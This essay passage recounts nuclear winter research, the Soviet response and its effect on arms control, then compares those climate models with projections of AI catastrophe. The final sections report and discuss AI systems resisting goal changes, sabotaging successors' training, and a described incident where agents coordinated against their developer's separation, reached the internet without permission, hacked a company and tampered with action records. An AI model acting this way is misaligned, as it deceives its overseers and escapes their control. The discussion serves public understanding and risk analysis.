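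In the same month as the second Pentagon report, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a review called *Nuclear Winter: Uncertainties Surround the Long-Term Effects of Nuclear War*. By then both the Pentagon and the auditors were presenting uncertainty as central to the subject.

Scouras and colleagues report that Reagan cited nuclear winter to justify his missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative. The Pentagon made the same case in 1986. The argument was that a shield that destroyed most of the missiles in flight would leave fewer explosions and less smoke.

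Sagan had answered this argument in advance. Even optimistic experts expected 5 to 30 percent of attacking missiles to get through. If all 18,000 strategic warheads were launched, 900 to 5,400 would explode at those rates, enough to reach or exceed his threshold. He added that most competent estimates were much worse, 50 to 99 percent, and that the other side could build more missiles to overwhelm the shield. Some systems would also intercept warheads close to the ground, where the explosions could start fires.

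An imperfect shield could still reduce the smoke, and any reduction might help if the effects grow gradually with the amount of smoke. But the calculation assumes that both superpowers have such a shield, which neither had in the 1980s, and that neither builds more weapons in response.

### Why official interest faded

By 1994 scientists had almost stopped publishing major studies of nuclear winter. When they started again in 2007, Congress did not resume the hearings it had held in the 1980s. Scouras and colleagues consider four explanations for the government's loss of interest.

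Their main explanation is the end of the Cold War. A war between the superpowers seemed much less likely, both countries reduced their arsenals, and research money went elsewhere. The timing fits only partly, because in their own count publications peaked soon after 1983 and had fallen to one or two a year by 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Their count includes only the papers they chose to review, so it is a rough measure of government interest. The end of the Cold War also can't explain why officials stayed so quiet after relations with Russia and China worsened. Scouras and colleagues attribute the recent National Academies review to interest from only a few members of Congress.

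They also point to the lack of an acceptable policy. The most certain remedy was to eliminate most of the world's nuclear weapons, but every nuclear power would have had to agree, and there would have had to be a reliable way to detect cheating. Officials who thought this impossible or dangerous had little reason to keep studying a problem they could not solve. This explanation fits the early decline better, because the argument over deep cuts had deadlocked by 1986.

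A third explanation is that the science remained uncertain. It did, but governments often plan for dangers they can't measure precisely, including their enemies' intentions. Scouras and colleagues themselves observe that some officials found it convenient to question the science because they disliked the proposed policies. Uncertainty may therefore have been partly a justification for a choice officials had already made.

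The last explanation is politics. Several of the scientists who gave the warning were known opponents of the arms race, and Sagan published his recommendations in the same season as his results. This gave officials an excuse to dismiss the research as campaigning. But most researchers in the field stayed out of policy debates, and Scouras and colleagues say the charge that the science was purely political has been largely discredited. They also find that both supporters' and sceptics' views on nuclear winter closely follow their views on nuclear weapons.

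In their 2023 essay, Scouras and colleagues put more weight on strategic reasons. No country can remove the danger alone, and a country that appears more worried than its rivals may be at a disadvantage in a crisis. Both reasons still apply. A defence minister who took nuclear winter seriously would have grounds for not saying so in public, so official silence is a poor guide to what governments privately think of the science.

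## The Soviet response and the effect on arms reductions

From late 1983, Soviet government spokesmen described nuclear winter as a proven fact and used it to argue against American weapons. Soviet scientists had also produced the first three-dimensional simulation of the effect. After Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, he proposed deep cuts in nuclear arms, and some of the scientists behind the original warning later claimed part of the credit.

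### The model at the Computing Centre

Vladimir Aleksandrov was a mathematician at the Computing Centre of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In 1976 his superiors moved him from the physics of gases to climate research, and in 1978 they sent him to the United States to learn about weather models and adapt one to slower Soviet computers. In 1983 Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy, probably assigned him to study nuclear winter. Nikita Moiseev, the centre's deputy director, supervised the work. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment that the US government released with cuts in 2010, describes Aleksandrov's career.

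Leon Goure, an American political scientist writing for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, explains how the model worked in *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986* (1986). The centre had developed the model in the 1970s to study the greenhouse effect and other climatic changes. Its atmosphere came from an American model of 1971, had two layers and reached a height of about 12 kilometres. The Soviet scientists added a simple model of the upper ocean.

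Each grid cell spanned 12 degrees of latitude and 15 degrees of longitude. At the latitude of Moscow, one cell covered about twice the area of France, so the model could hardly distinguish a coast from the land behind it. Simulating one year took about 40 hours on the centre's BESM-6 computer. Aleksandrov estimated that an American Cray-1 would need eight minutes.

Even so, Aleksandrov and his colleague Georgiy Stenchikov were ahead of American groups in two respects. In 1983 they simulated a nuclear winter in three dimensions, with an ocean whose temperature could change. In 1984 they simulated smoke moving with the winds, before Thompson published his own simulation of this.

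The two Soviet scientists' results were far too cold, mainly because they assumed too much smoke. They used a war of 10,000 megatons, twice the TTAPS baseline, and the million square kilometres of burning forest from Crutzen and Birks. They also misread the TTAPS figure for optical depth, which covered all the light that smoke and dust would absorb or scatter, and treated all of it as absorption. Goure reports an estimate by MacCracken that this was equivalent to about 1,000 million tonnes of smoke, compared with 225 million in the TTAPS baseline. The CIA put it at about 700 million.

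With so much smoke, the model cooled the United States by about 40°C. The CIA contrasted this with a drop of around 10°C in Western models that included the oceans. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because Covey's group had found that land cooled by an average of 25°C after a July war. But some later Soviet results were hard to believe. In the 1984 version, Central America was about 60°C colder 99 days after the war.

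In 1985 Stenchikov and P. Carl, of the East German Academy of Sciences, corrected the error by reducing the optical depth from 7 to 2.2. By the earlier formula for direct sunlight, that raises the share reaching the ground from about 0.1 percent to about 11 percent. According to Goure, Soviet spokesmen ignored the correction. A team at the same centre, led by Yuri Svirezhev, also mostly ignored it and used the 1983 temperatures to predict that a July war would kill all vegetation north of the equator. Western scientists criticised the team's study so heavily that the SCOPE committee gave it only minor consideration.

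### The limits of independent confirmation

Georgy Golitsyn and Alexander Ginzburg, of the Academy's Institute of Atmospheric Physics, started from Martian dust storms, as Sagan's group had done. They built a simple two-level model of the atmosphere and got results that Soviet scientists called "rather close" to Sagan's. This was a useful check on the idea that a dark layer high in the air cools the ground, but not on the amount of smoke, because the two men took their smoke estimates from Western papers, mainly Crutzen and Birks.

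Aleksandrov's work had the same limitation. The Soviet group had taken its war scenario and smoke figures from TTAPS and from Crutzen and Birks. When Soviet scientists told the Washington conference by satellite that they had independently reached roughly the same conclusions, the audience took this as two rival countries confirming each other. The agreement was evidence that a different model would also predict severe cold from a large amount of smoke, but the amount of smoke was the more doubtful part of the calculation.

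The CIA called the Soviet work replication more than verification, but acknowledged in a footnote that a few Western scientists considered the research original and independent. Turco and Thompson at first dismissed Aleksandrov's model as weak and obsolete, then withdrew the criticism and praised him as a pioneer. The modelling deserved the praise, but that does not make the smoke estimate independent.

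### What each side gained from the exchanges

American and Soviet climate scientists had been visiting each other under an agreement signed in 1972. In 1978, 1980 and 1982, Aleksandrov worked at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, where he could use a Cray-1 supercomputer. He took home two versions of a general circulation model that the Soviet weather service had been unable to get.

Golitsyn attended the private review of the TTAPS findings in April 1983. By August the Computing Centre had prepared a report in English for a conference at Erice in Sicily. The CIA found this speed highly unusual for Soviet science, which suffered from slow computers and a shortage of computer paper. The agency credited Velikhov with finding the resources.

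At Erice, Velikhov and Edward Teller signed an agreement to share research on the effects of nuclear war. As a result, a small American group, mostly from Livermore, met 27 Soviet scientists in Moscow in August 1984. Moiseev told the meeting that the main question was settled. The climatologist Mikhail Budyko disagreed, saying that small differences between models could produce very different results and that there had been too much duplication. Kirill Kondratyev, who studied particles in the atmosphere, pointed out that pollution seldom rises above the clouds, which suggested that clouds remove much of it.

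Soviet scientists disagreed with one another, at least in front of foreign colleagues. The physicist Sergei Kapitza wanted to know how and when to take the joint findings to the peoples of the world, although, as Goure remarks, the meeting had produced more disagreements than agreements.

The Soviet side gained models, computer time and a place in an important international debate, while the Americans received much less of what they wanted. At the Washington conference, Sagan had asked for measurements of debris from Soviet nuclear tests and smoke from large Soviet fires, and for Soviet views on what a war would look like. Turco complained in September 1984 that hardly any useful data had arrived. Two Soviet papers on large fires had been on the programme in Moscow, but nobody presented them.

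American scientists also proposed running the same inputs through Soviet and American climate models, but the Soviet side did not take it up. The test could have quickly shown how much of the extreme cooling in the Soviet results came from the smoke and how much from the model. The National Academies recommended the same kind of test in 2025.

### A warning aimed abroad

According to the CIA, Moscow directed its campaign mainly at foreign scientists, hoping they would persuade their publics and governments that the United States had too many nuclear weapons. Soviet speakers stressed that no defence could stop a nuclear attack and that American actions were the main cause of the arms race. By the autumn of 1984, Soviet broadcasts and press releases for foreign audiences were mentioning nuclear winter about once a week.

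The 100-megaton case served this purpose well because Soviet officials, who accused the United States of planning a limited nuclear war, could now argue that even a small one would be suicidal. In August 1984 Moiseev wrote that 100 to 150 megatons on major cities would be enough to "ensure the end of life on earth", a claim that nothing in the TTAPS paper supported.

Soviet writers also turned the theory against Reagan's missile defence programme. A January 1986 article in the newspaper *Izvestiya* argued that any shield would let a few warheads through, and that these could still freeze the Americans it was meant to protect. Sagan had made a similar argument in *Foreign Affairs*. Soviet broadcasters added a weaker argument, citing an American scientist who thought that lasers in space might themselves start enough fires to cause a nuclear winter.

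When Thompson and Schneider published their milder results in 1986, the Soviet army newspaper *Red Star* accused them of trying to "warm up" the nuclear winter. *Pravda* suggested that the Pentagon was behind the new findings. Neither newspaper mentioned Stenchikov's own correction of the year before.

The Soviet public heard much less. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov first published their study in English, and an abridged Russian version followed in 1984. Soviet newspapers ran a few long articles that summer, but coverage then declined. Goure suggests that officials may have worried about frightening citizens into thinking defence was pointless. The domestic press also avoided the awkward contradiction between Soviet warnings of a climatic catastrophe and Soviet opposition to deep cuts in the country's own strategic missiles.

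### What American analysts concluded

The CIA did not expect nuclear winter to change Soviet weapons policy. It thought Soviet leaders found the science unconvincing and, more importantly, saw no sign that the United States was changing its own forces. Velikhov claimed to have personally briefed the foreign minister, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, but the CIA admitted that the leaders' private views were "not known".

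It also identified reasons for them to worry. Soviet strategy called for massive strikes early in a war, and these could ruin the Soviet Union even if most of the explosions took place in America. The prevailing winds would carry smoke from the United States and Europe to the Soviet Union faster than Soviet smoke would reach America. Soviet farming might also suffer more because its crops were less varied and grew in fewer areas.

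The CIA therefore suggested watching how much food Soviet officials stored. Soviet civil defence planned for about 30 days of survival, after which fallout would be less dangerous. If officials started storing food for a year, they were probably taking nuclear winter seriously. Goure found no such change. As Scouras and colleagues report, he told the Senate that there was "no public indication" that nuclear winter had influenced Soviet strategic doctrine or civil defence planning. In his 1986 study he added that Soviet military and civil defence writers ignored the subject.

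Weinberger's *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (1985) includes a section on Soviet activities. Scouras and colleagues quote his complaint that the Soviets tended to "mirror back to us our own technical analysis" and exploit it for propaganda.

These three accounts are detailed but not independent. All came from inside the American defence and intelligence system and drew on many of the same conferences and scientists. Goure used only open sources, so he could not rule out a secret change in war plans. He also tended to see propaganda everywhere. He treated the Soviet scientists' failure to correct their error as propaganda, then suggested that they might have corrected it mainly to protect their credibility. By that reasoning, nothing they did could have counted as honest science. Stenchikov was still working on the problem with Robock in 2007, which suggests a simpler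 explanation, that his interest in it was scientific.

### The claim that the KGB invented the theory

Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, went further than the CIA. He told the journalist Pete Earley, in interviews for a book published in 2008, that the KGB, the Soviet security service, was behind the theory. He said the KGB's head, Yuri Andropov, wanted to stop the deployment of Pershing II missiles in Europe. According to Tretyakov, Soviet scientists produced a false report on the climate after a nuclear war, and the KGB fed its claims to peace groups, environmentalists and the journal *Ambio*.

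The documented origin of the research contradicts this. *Ambio* did publish the first paper, but Crutzen and Birks came to the question of smoke while working on ozone, and the TTAPS calculation grew out of American work on Mars and volcanoes. Neither study relied on a Soviet report.

The CIA also had good reason to expose a Soviet invention, but it instead traced Soviet research on nuclear winter "almost entirely" to American ideas, data and models. It dated the start of that research to 1983, a year after the *Ambio* paper. Its analysts had questioned a Soviet scientist who had recently defected and knew the people involved.

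A rumour could have distorted some earlier Soviet work. Kondratyev estimated that nuclear tests up to 1963 had cooled the Northern Hemisphere by about 0.3°C, and scaled this up to about 10°C for a 10,000-megaton war. But he attributed the cooling to nitrogen dioxide gas, while Crutzen and Birks were concerned with smoke. Tretyakov may have had this research in mind, but that is a guess.

His claim is much stronger if it means only that Soviet agencies promoted the theory. The CIA described a large and well-coordinated campaign, and the KGB may well have taken part. The released text of the CIA's assessment mostly describes the work of scientists and official committees. The government withheld eight pages, apparently from an annex on the Soviet "network", so readers cannot tell from the assessment how large the KGB's role was. Even if the KGB did promote the theory, that would not affect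 the smoke estimates, which Western scientists had made first and were already revising.

### Aleksandrov's disappearance

Aleksandrov vanished in Madrid on 31 March 1985, after attending a conference of nuclear-free local authorities in Córdoba. Nobody has established what happened to him. Acquaintances later gave conflicting accounts of how much he resisted when people drove him towards the Soviet embassy. Some American colleagues at first kept quiet about his absence because they thought he might have defected.

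No public evidence has confirmed any of the stories about what happened to him. One theory is that he defected, and another is that the KGB seized him because he was about to defect or disown his results. Goure reports that Soviet propaganda blamed an American plot to silence him. In 1987 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence, reportedly accused the CIA's deputy director, Robert Gates, of holding him. These stories have no bearing on the climate effects, which other scientists were by then studying with better models.

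### The effect on public debate

The historian Paul Rubinson argues that other historians have been too quick to dismiss the political movement around nuclear winter. In his view, it influenced the American debate over nuclear weapons despite the scientific and political quarrels, and also found an audience in the Soviet Union. His sources include papers of the Moscow Trust Group, a small independent peace group that the Soviet authorities harassed.

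There is strong American evidence that the theory put questions on the official agenda that had not been there in 1982. Congress held repeated hearings and made the Pentagon report on the subject twice. Scouras and colleagues report that a law covering 1986 and 1987 also required the United States to hold talks with the Soviet Union on joint studies of the effects of nuclear war. In the Soviet Union, the government controlled the press, so the amount of coverage is weak evidence of what people thought. Papers from independent activists are better evidence, though they come from a tiny minority.

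### The effect on what leaders said

The leaders of both superpowers eventually spoke about nuclear winter. Burr (2024), who edited a collection of declassified documents for the National Security Archive, notes that Reagan called it "theoretically possible". In February 1985 Reagan told the *New York Times* that a single volcano had once caused a year without a summer and asked what a whole nuclear exchange might do.

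Reagan's best-known statement on nuclear war predates the TTAPS study. He and Gorbachev jointly declared at their Geneva summit in November 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, but Reagan had used almost the same words in a radio address in April 1982.

The table sets Gorbachev's most relevant statements beside one by Velikhov, who became one of his scientific advisers.

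| Date | Speaker and setting | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Velikhov, introduction to an English-language Soviet book on nuclear war | The climate findings mean that security can no longer depend on more and better weapons |
| January 1986 | Gorbachev, public proposal | All nuclear weapons should be eliminated by 2000 |
| May 1986 | Gorbachev, television address after the Chernobyl accident | The world's arsenals could cause thousands of far worse disasters |
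| October 1986 | Gorbachev, private Politburo meeting before the Reykjavik summit | The Soviet Union would lose an arms race that it could not afford |
| September 2000 | Gorbachev, interview with the American journalist Mark Hertsgaard | Russian and American models of nuclear winter were "a great stimulus" to act |

The 2000 interview is the strongest evidence that nuclear winter influenced Gorbachev, because he made the decisions and named the models himself. But he was speaking almost nine years after leaving office, to an interviewer who had just praised his courage in reversing the arms race. A former leader might well remember a moral reason more readily than a financial one in that setting.

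The Politburo remark, which Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote down, is better evidence of what worried him at the time, because he was explaining to colleagues in private why they should make concessions. The two statements are compatible, since Gorbachev could have feared both bankruptcy and a climatic catastrophe. Velikhov was well placed to tell him about the climate research, but it is much harder to show that Gorbachev would have acted differently without it.

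### The effect on weapons

Scouras and colleagues found it "unclear" whether either government changed its nuclear policy or strategy because of nuclear winter. They call it "particularly speculative" to say that the theory was a major factor in ending the Cold War or in the later arms cuts. This does not contradict Rubinson, whose argument is about debate, since Congress can debate a theory for years without any reduction in warheads.

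The first treaty to consider is the one that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the SS-20 and the Pershing II, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. Several other causes explain it better than nuclear winter does:

- **The peace movement.** Reagan had offered to give up the planned American missiles in exchange for the Soviet ones in November 1981, during large protests in western Europe. The treaty closely followed that offer, which he made before anyone had published a warning about smoke.
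- **Economics.** Gorbachev wanted to move resources from the military to a struggling economy. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that a deal on these missiles also include limits on Reagan's missile defence programme, which opened the way to the treaty.
- **Gorbachev's own aims.** He halted Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and proposed abolishing nuclear weapons five months later. Nuclear winter may have contributed to these aims, but so may many older fears of nuclear war.
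- **Chernobyl.** The reactor accident of April 1986 came too late to inspire those first steps, but it probably strengthened his resolve. It gave Soviet leaders direct experience of radioactive contamination, and Goure found that Soviet propaganda then moved from the climate to radiation.

The treaty's terms also fit poorly with a climatic motive. Sagan's argument was about the 18,000 strategic warheads, and the treaty did not limit any of them. Negotiators may have started with the weapons they could agree on, but nothing in that choice suggests they were trying to reduce the smoke from a nuclear war.

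The American stockpile was slightly bigger in 1987 than in 1983, by the Department of Energy's count, and fell steeply only around 1991 and 1992, as the Soviet Union collapsed. American officials had not forgotten the danger. An interagency study from 1988, included in Burr's collection, projected severe disruption of the food supply. Yet none of the later treaties used Sagan's threshold as its target. The New START treaty of 2010 still allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, a total of 3,100, well above the 500 to 2,000 at which Sagan thought a climatic catastrophe could begin.

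## How projections of AI catastrophe compare with the nuclear winter models

Sagan's critics could put less smoke into a climate model and see how much less the land cooled. Nobody can run a similar test for a catastrophe caused by AI, because no agreed equations connect a more capable AI system to harm on a global scale. Projections of such a catastrophe rely instead on written scenarios, expert opinion, trends in what AI systems can do, and arguments about what very capable systems would aim for.

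### What takes the place of a climate model

According to the argument about aims, a system can pursue almost any goal better if it keeps running, gains resources and stops people from changing the goal. If developers train a system to pursue something they did not intend, it may therefore work against them once it is capable enough. This argument gives a reason to expect conflict, but no date or probability. Crutzen and Birks could look up how much light a gram of smoke blocks, but nobody can measure the aims of a system that does not exist yet.

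In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested how AI might become so capable. A machine that surpassed people at designing machines could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that capabilities might then advance faster than safety research, deliberation inside AI companies and society's ability to respond.

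Scenarios turn such arguments into a story with dates. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over coding and then AI research during 2027, and each generation builds a more intelligent successor. In one possible ending, summarised in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), the systems destroy humanity by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres.

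Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a detailed story offers specific hypotheses, even if each one is unlikely. TTAPS had taken a similar approach when it calculated the effects of particular wars.

Measured trends are closer to ordinary science. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. That length doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continues, by mid-2028 AI systems will complete tasks that take an expert several months. But the trend doesn't explain what causes the growth, so it can't be used to predict when the growth might stop.

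Survey forecasts about the near future can also be checked against what happened, unlike forecasts of human extinction. In one survey, forecasters expected AI systems to score 88 percent on a standard programming test by the end of 2025, and the best system scored 81 percent. The same forecasters expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half the revenue they did, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

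### One projection, step by step

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, combine measurements, a mathematical model and arguments about aims. The 22 authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. One of the dangers they consider is that people lose control of AI.

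TTAPS modeled a chain of four steps: fires, smoke, sunlight and temperature. A catastrophe through loss of control of AI also has four steps: AI systems become able to do AI research by themselves, people lose control of the resulting systems, those systems find a way to do enormous harm, and governments and companies fail to stop them.

#### Capability

The first step has the most measurements to support it. Anthropic reports that AI systems completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. But GPT-6, for example, still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

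Chan and colleagues estimate that AI systems could do as much research as 20 million human researchers. OpenAI has enough computing power to produce about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. They divide the first number by the second, allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction, and assume that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems.

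Millions of extra researchers would not help much if new ideas became hard enough to find. The authors represent this contest with an equation that economists use for innovation:

growth rate of software quality = c × A^(λ − β)

Here A is the quality of AI software and c is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when research labour increases, and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research labour. Progress therefore accelerates if r, the ratio of λ to β, is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

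The economists Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. With their average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine take about 17 months. By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

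The result is very sensitive to r. For one of the three areas, the 90 percent range runs from 0.73 to 2.1, and for another it also extends below 1. The table is illustrative and holds β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 21% longer | About 8 years |
| 1.0 | The same | About 3.4 years |
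| 1.39 (the average used above) | 24% shorter | About 1.4 years |
| 2.1 | 54% shorter | About 8 months |

Crutzen and Birks had a similar problem with their estimate of the lost sunlight, but scientists could narrow that range by measuring smoke. Ho and Whitfill had to measure research labour by counting the researchers named on published papers, and their data come from years when computing power was also growing fast. Some of the progress they credit to better software may have come from the extra computing power, which would make their estimate of r too high. They also left out some kinds of improvement, which would make it too low.

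The equation also leaves out other obstacles. If experiments need more computing power as the largest models grow, the limited data suggest that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is impossible. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence on how much that would slow progress. They also point out that economists have tested such equations only on growth of a few percent a year. TTAPS had similarly used its volcano models beyond the range in which they had been tested.

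#### Control, harm and response

No equation covers the other three steps. Chan and colleagues argue that people who do less of the research will have fewer chances to notice problems and will gradually lose the expertise to fix them. Developers could use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. A system with the wrong aims might also sabotage the training of its successors. These mechanisms are plausible, but Chan and colleagues don't estimate how likely they are.

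Researchers writing in Scientific American asked whether AI could kill every human being through nuclear war, disease or climate change, and concluded that it would be very hard but not completely impossible. They thought that even if an AI system launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. That judgment depends partly on the disputed smoke estimates. They also looked only at extinction, and an AI system could kill a great many people, or take power from them, without killing everyone.

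There is even less evidence about how society would respond. Chan and colleagues argue that some harms could spread faster than the defences against them. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer a vaccine. They also argue that society might have more time, because AI might become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it does at everything else, and because building new technologies would still take experiments, materials and permits. How governments would use that time is as hard to calculate as the decisions of leaders in a nuclear war.

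### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made enough dated predictions for a partial check. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, compared its forecasts for 2025 with what had happened.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
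| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over other companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months among the top American companies |

The group judged that measurable progress overall was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. At that rate, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of within 2027. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

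Forecasters are not the ideal judges of their own forecast, but these forecasters showed their working. They explained that averaging the individual predictions would have given a pace of 75 or 84 percent, and that they rejected this method because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. They also disclosed an error in a graph they had published with the scenario. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 0.66 times the predicted pace when measured against the faulty graph, and at 1.04 times when measured against a corrected one.

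An intelligence explosion depends most on how much AI speeds up AI research, and the evidence about this was poor. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. When Anthropic later surveyed its own technical staff, the median answer was that AI had doubled their coding speed. The two results come from different tools and settings, and the survey relies on people's impressions. The AI Futures Project admitted that it had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025 and wished it had better figures.

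The grades give evidence about the first of the four steps but very little about the others. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can grade whether a system shares its developers' aims until something goes badly wrong, so for now "aligned" is "a claim, not a measurement". The scenario could be right about revenue and test scores and still be wrong about AI turning against people.

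Kokotajlo's longer record doesn't test any prediction about losing control of AI either. In 2021 he described what he expected from AI over the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of his co-authors, praises how much he got right but also lists misses. He expected American restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI victory at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022.

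### Why forecasts differ so much

Forecasts of when AI will transform the world have moved back and forth. HotNews.ro reported that by January 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and had revised their date for superintelligence to 2034. In late 2026, a new METR report led many forecasters to bring their dates forward again.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives the fullest account of that shift in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He writes that the researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause in development. Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, which he says is lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. He suspects that many people were only catching up with information they should have used months earlier.

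Estimates of the danger itself differ even more. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of catastrophe at 99.99 percent. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who founded AMI Labs, calls any figure a wild guess and thinks such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people who give such numbers mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

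Splitting the projection into steps shows how reasonable-looking opinions can lead to such different totals. If someone gives each of the four steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has about a 41 percent chance. At 50 percent per step the total is about 6 percent, and at 20 percent it is less than 0.2 percent. Someone who reaches 99.99 percent by this route has to be almost certain of every step. There may be other routes to catastrophe, which would raise all these totals.

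More data may not make the AI forecasts agree. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI explains that two people can expect the same test scores and still disagree about when AI will match people at most work, because one thinks the tests are a poor guide to when that will happen. It gives Lifland and the company Mechanize as an example. In nuclear winter research, by contrast, Mills and the Los Alamos group disagreed about the fires but agreed on what a given amount of soot would do.

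### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents hacking tests and intended each to work alone. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked the company to get private information. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

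This is real evidence about the second step. AI systems got past their developer's restrictions, worked together when the developer had meant to keep them apart, and tried to hide what they had done. Before 2026, a sceptic could say that such behaviour appeared only in staged demonstrations.

The break-in is weaker evidence about the agents' aims. OpenAI had asked them to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face. The break-in is consistent with the worry that a system will pursue its task by means nobody intended, but it doesn't show that the agents were seeking power or would have resisted being shut down.

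Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute both reported similar incidents of unauthorised behaviour during hacking tests in the summer of 2026. Olson (2026) reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of actions by their models that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most had caused no known harm in the real world. Without the total number of actions, nobody can tell whether such behaviour is common or extremely rare.

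Evidence from outside the laboratories is harder to interpret. In *AI #195* (November 2026), Mowshowitz noted another rise in what he called cyber incidents. Most of the affected organisations denied being attacked and said that AI had overloaded their systems or that the systems had crashed during urgent security updates.

Like the Kuwait oil fires, the break-in at Hugging Face was a partial test of a much larger event. It did not test whether an AI system could survive for long outside its developer's computers, improve itself there, or harm large numbers of people. The Kuwait fires are a reason for caution about extrapolating from small events to large ones, since small clouds of smoke turned out to behave differently from large ones. A larger AI incident could be worse or milder than the break-in suggests, because more capable systems might be better at hiding, but developers who have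 seen one escape might contain the next one better.

### Triggers, data and interests

Unlike a nuclear war, an intelligence explosion might have no obvious beginning. Chan and colleagues concede in a note that defining one precisely is "tricky". They suggest watching how much AI research is automated and how fast AI improves, but they do not say what level would count as the start. Two people could therefore look at the same figures and disagree about whether an intelligence explosion was already happening.

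Projections of AI catastrophe also have weaker analogues. Volcanoes and wildfires put particles into the atmosphere, so they test parts of the nuclear winter calculation directly. The closest technological analogue for AI is computer chips, which engineers have long used to design better chips without causing runaway progress. Chan and colleagues answer that chips never replaced the engineers, whereas AI could take over more and more of the research, so the analogy fails on the point most important to their argument.

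In the 1980s governments kept warhead yields and war plans secret, but any scientist with a laboratory could burn wood or oil and measure the smoke. For AI, private companies hold much of the essential information. Outsiders can't see how much of its research a company has automated. Nor can they see how it divides its spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, which they need to know to estimate r. The 26 percent figure comes from Anthropic itself. GovAI, the research centre where Chan works, summarised the paper in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which recommends putting auditors inside the companies.

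By late 2026 this had begun to happen. Mowshowitz describes the METR report that changed so many forecasts as coming from inside Anthropic. He writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI had announced it would allow some form of embedded evaluators, and had published figures on how well successive models predict text before further training. The National Academies committee had similar access when it examined classified work on smoke, but it was independent of the agencies whose weapons it was studying, which put it in a stronger position than evaluators who depend on a company's permission.

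The people giving the warnings have different interests too. The TTAPS scientists at NASA risked their funding by annoying the government. Several of the 2026 authors work for the companies they want governments to supervise, although they signed in a personal capacity, as InfoCom noted in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Claiming that AI may soon transform the world can help such a company raise money, and strict rules may hurt its smaller rivals more. But the authors also propose limits on how fast capabilities may grow, which would restrict their own employers. They also warn that a government could misuse such powers to slow every company except a favoured one.

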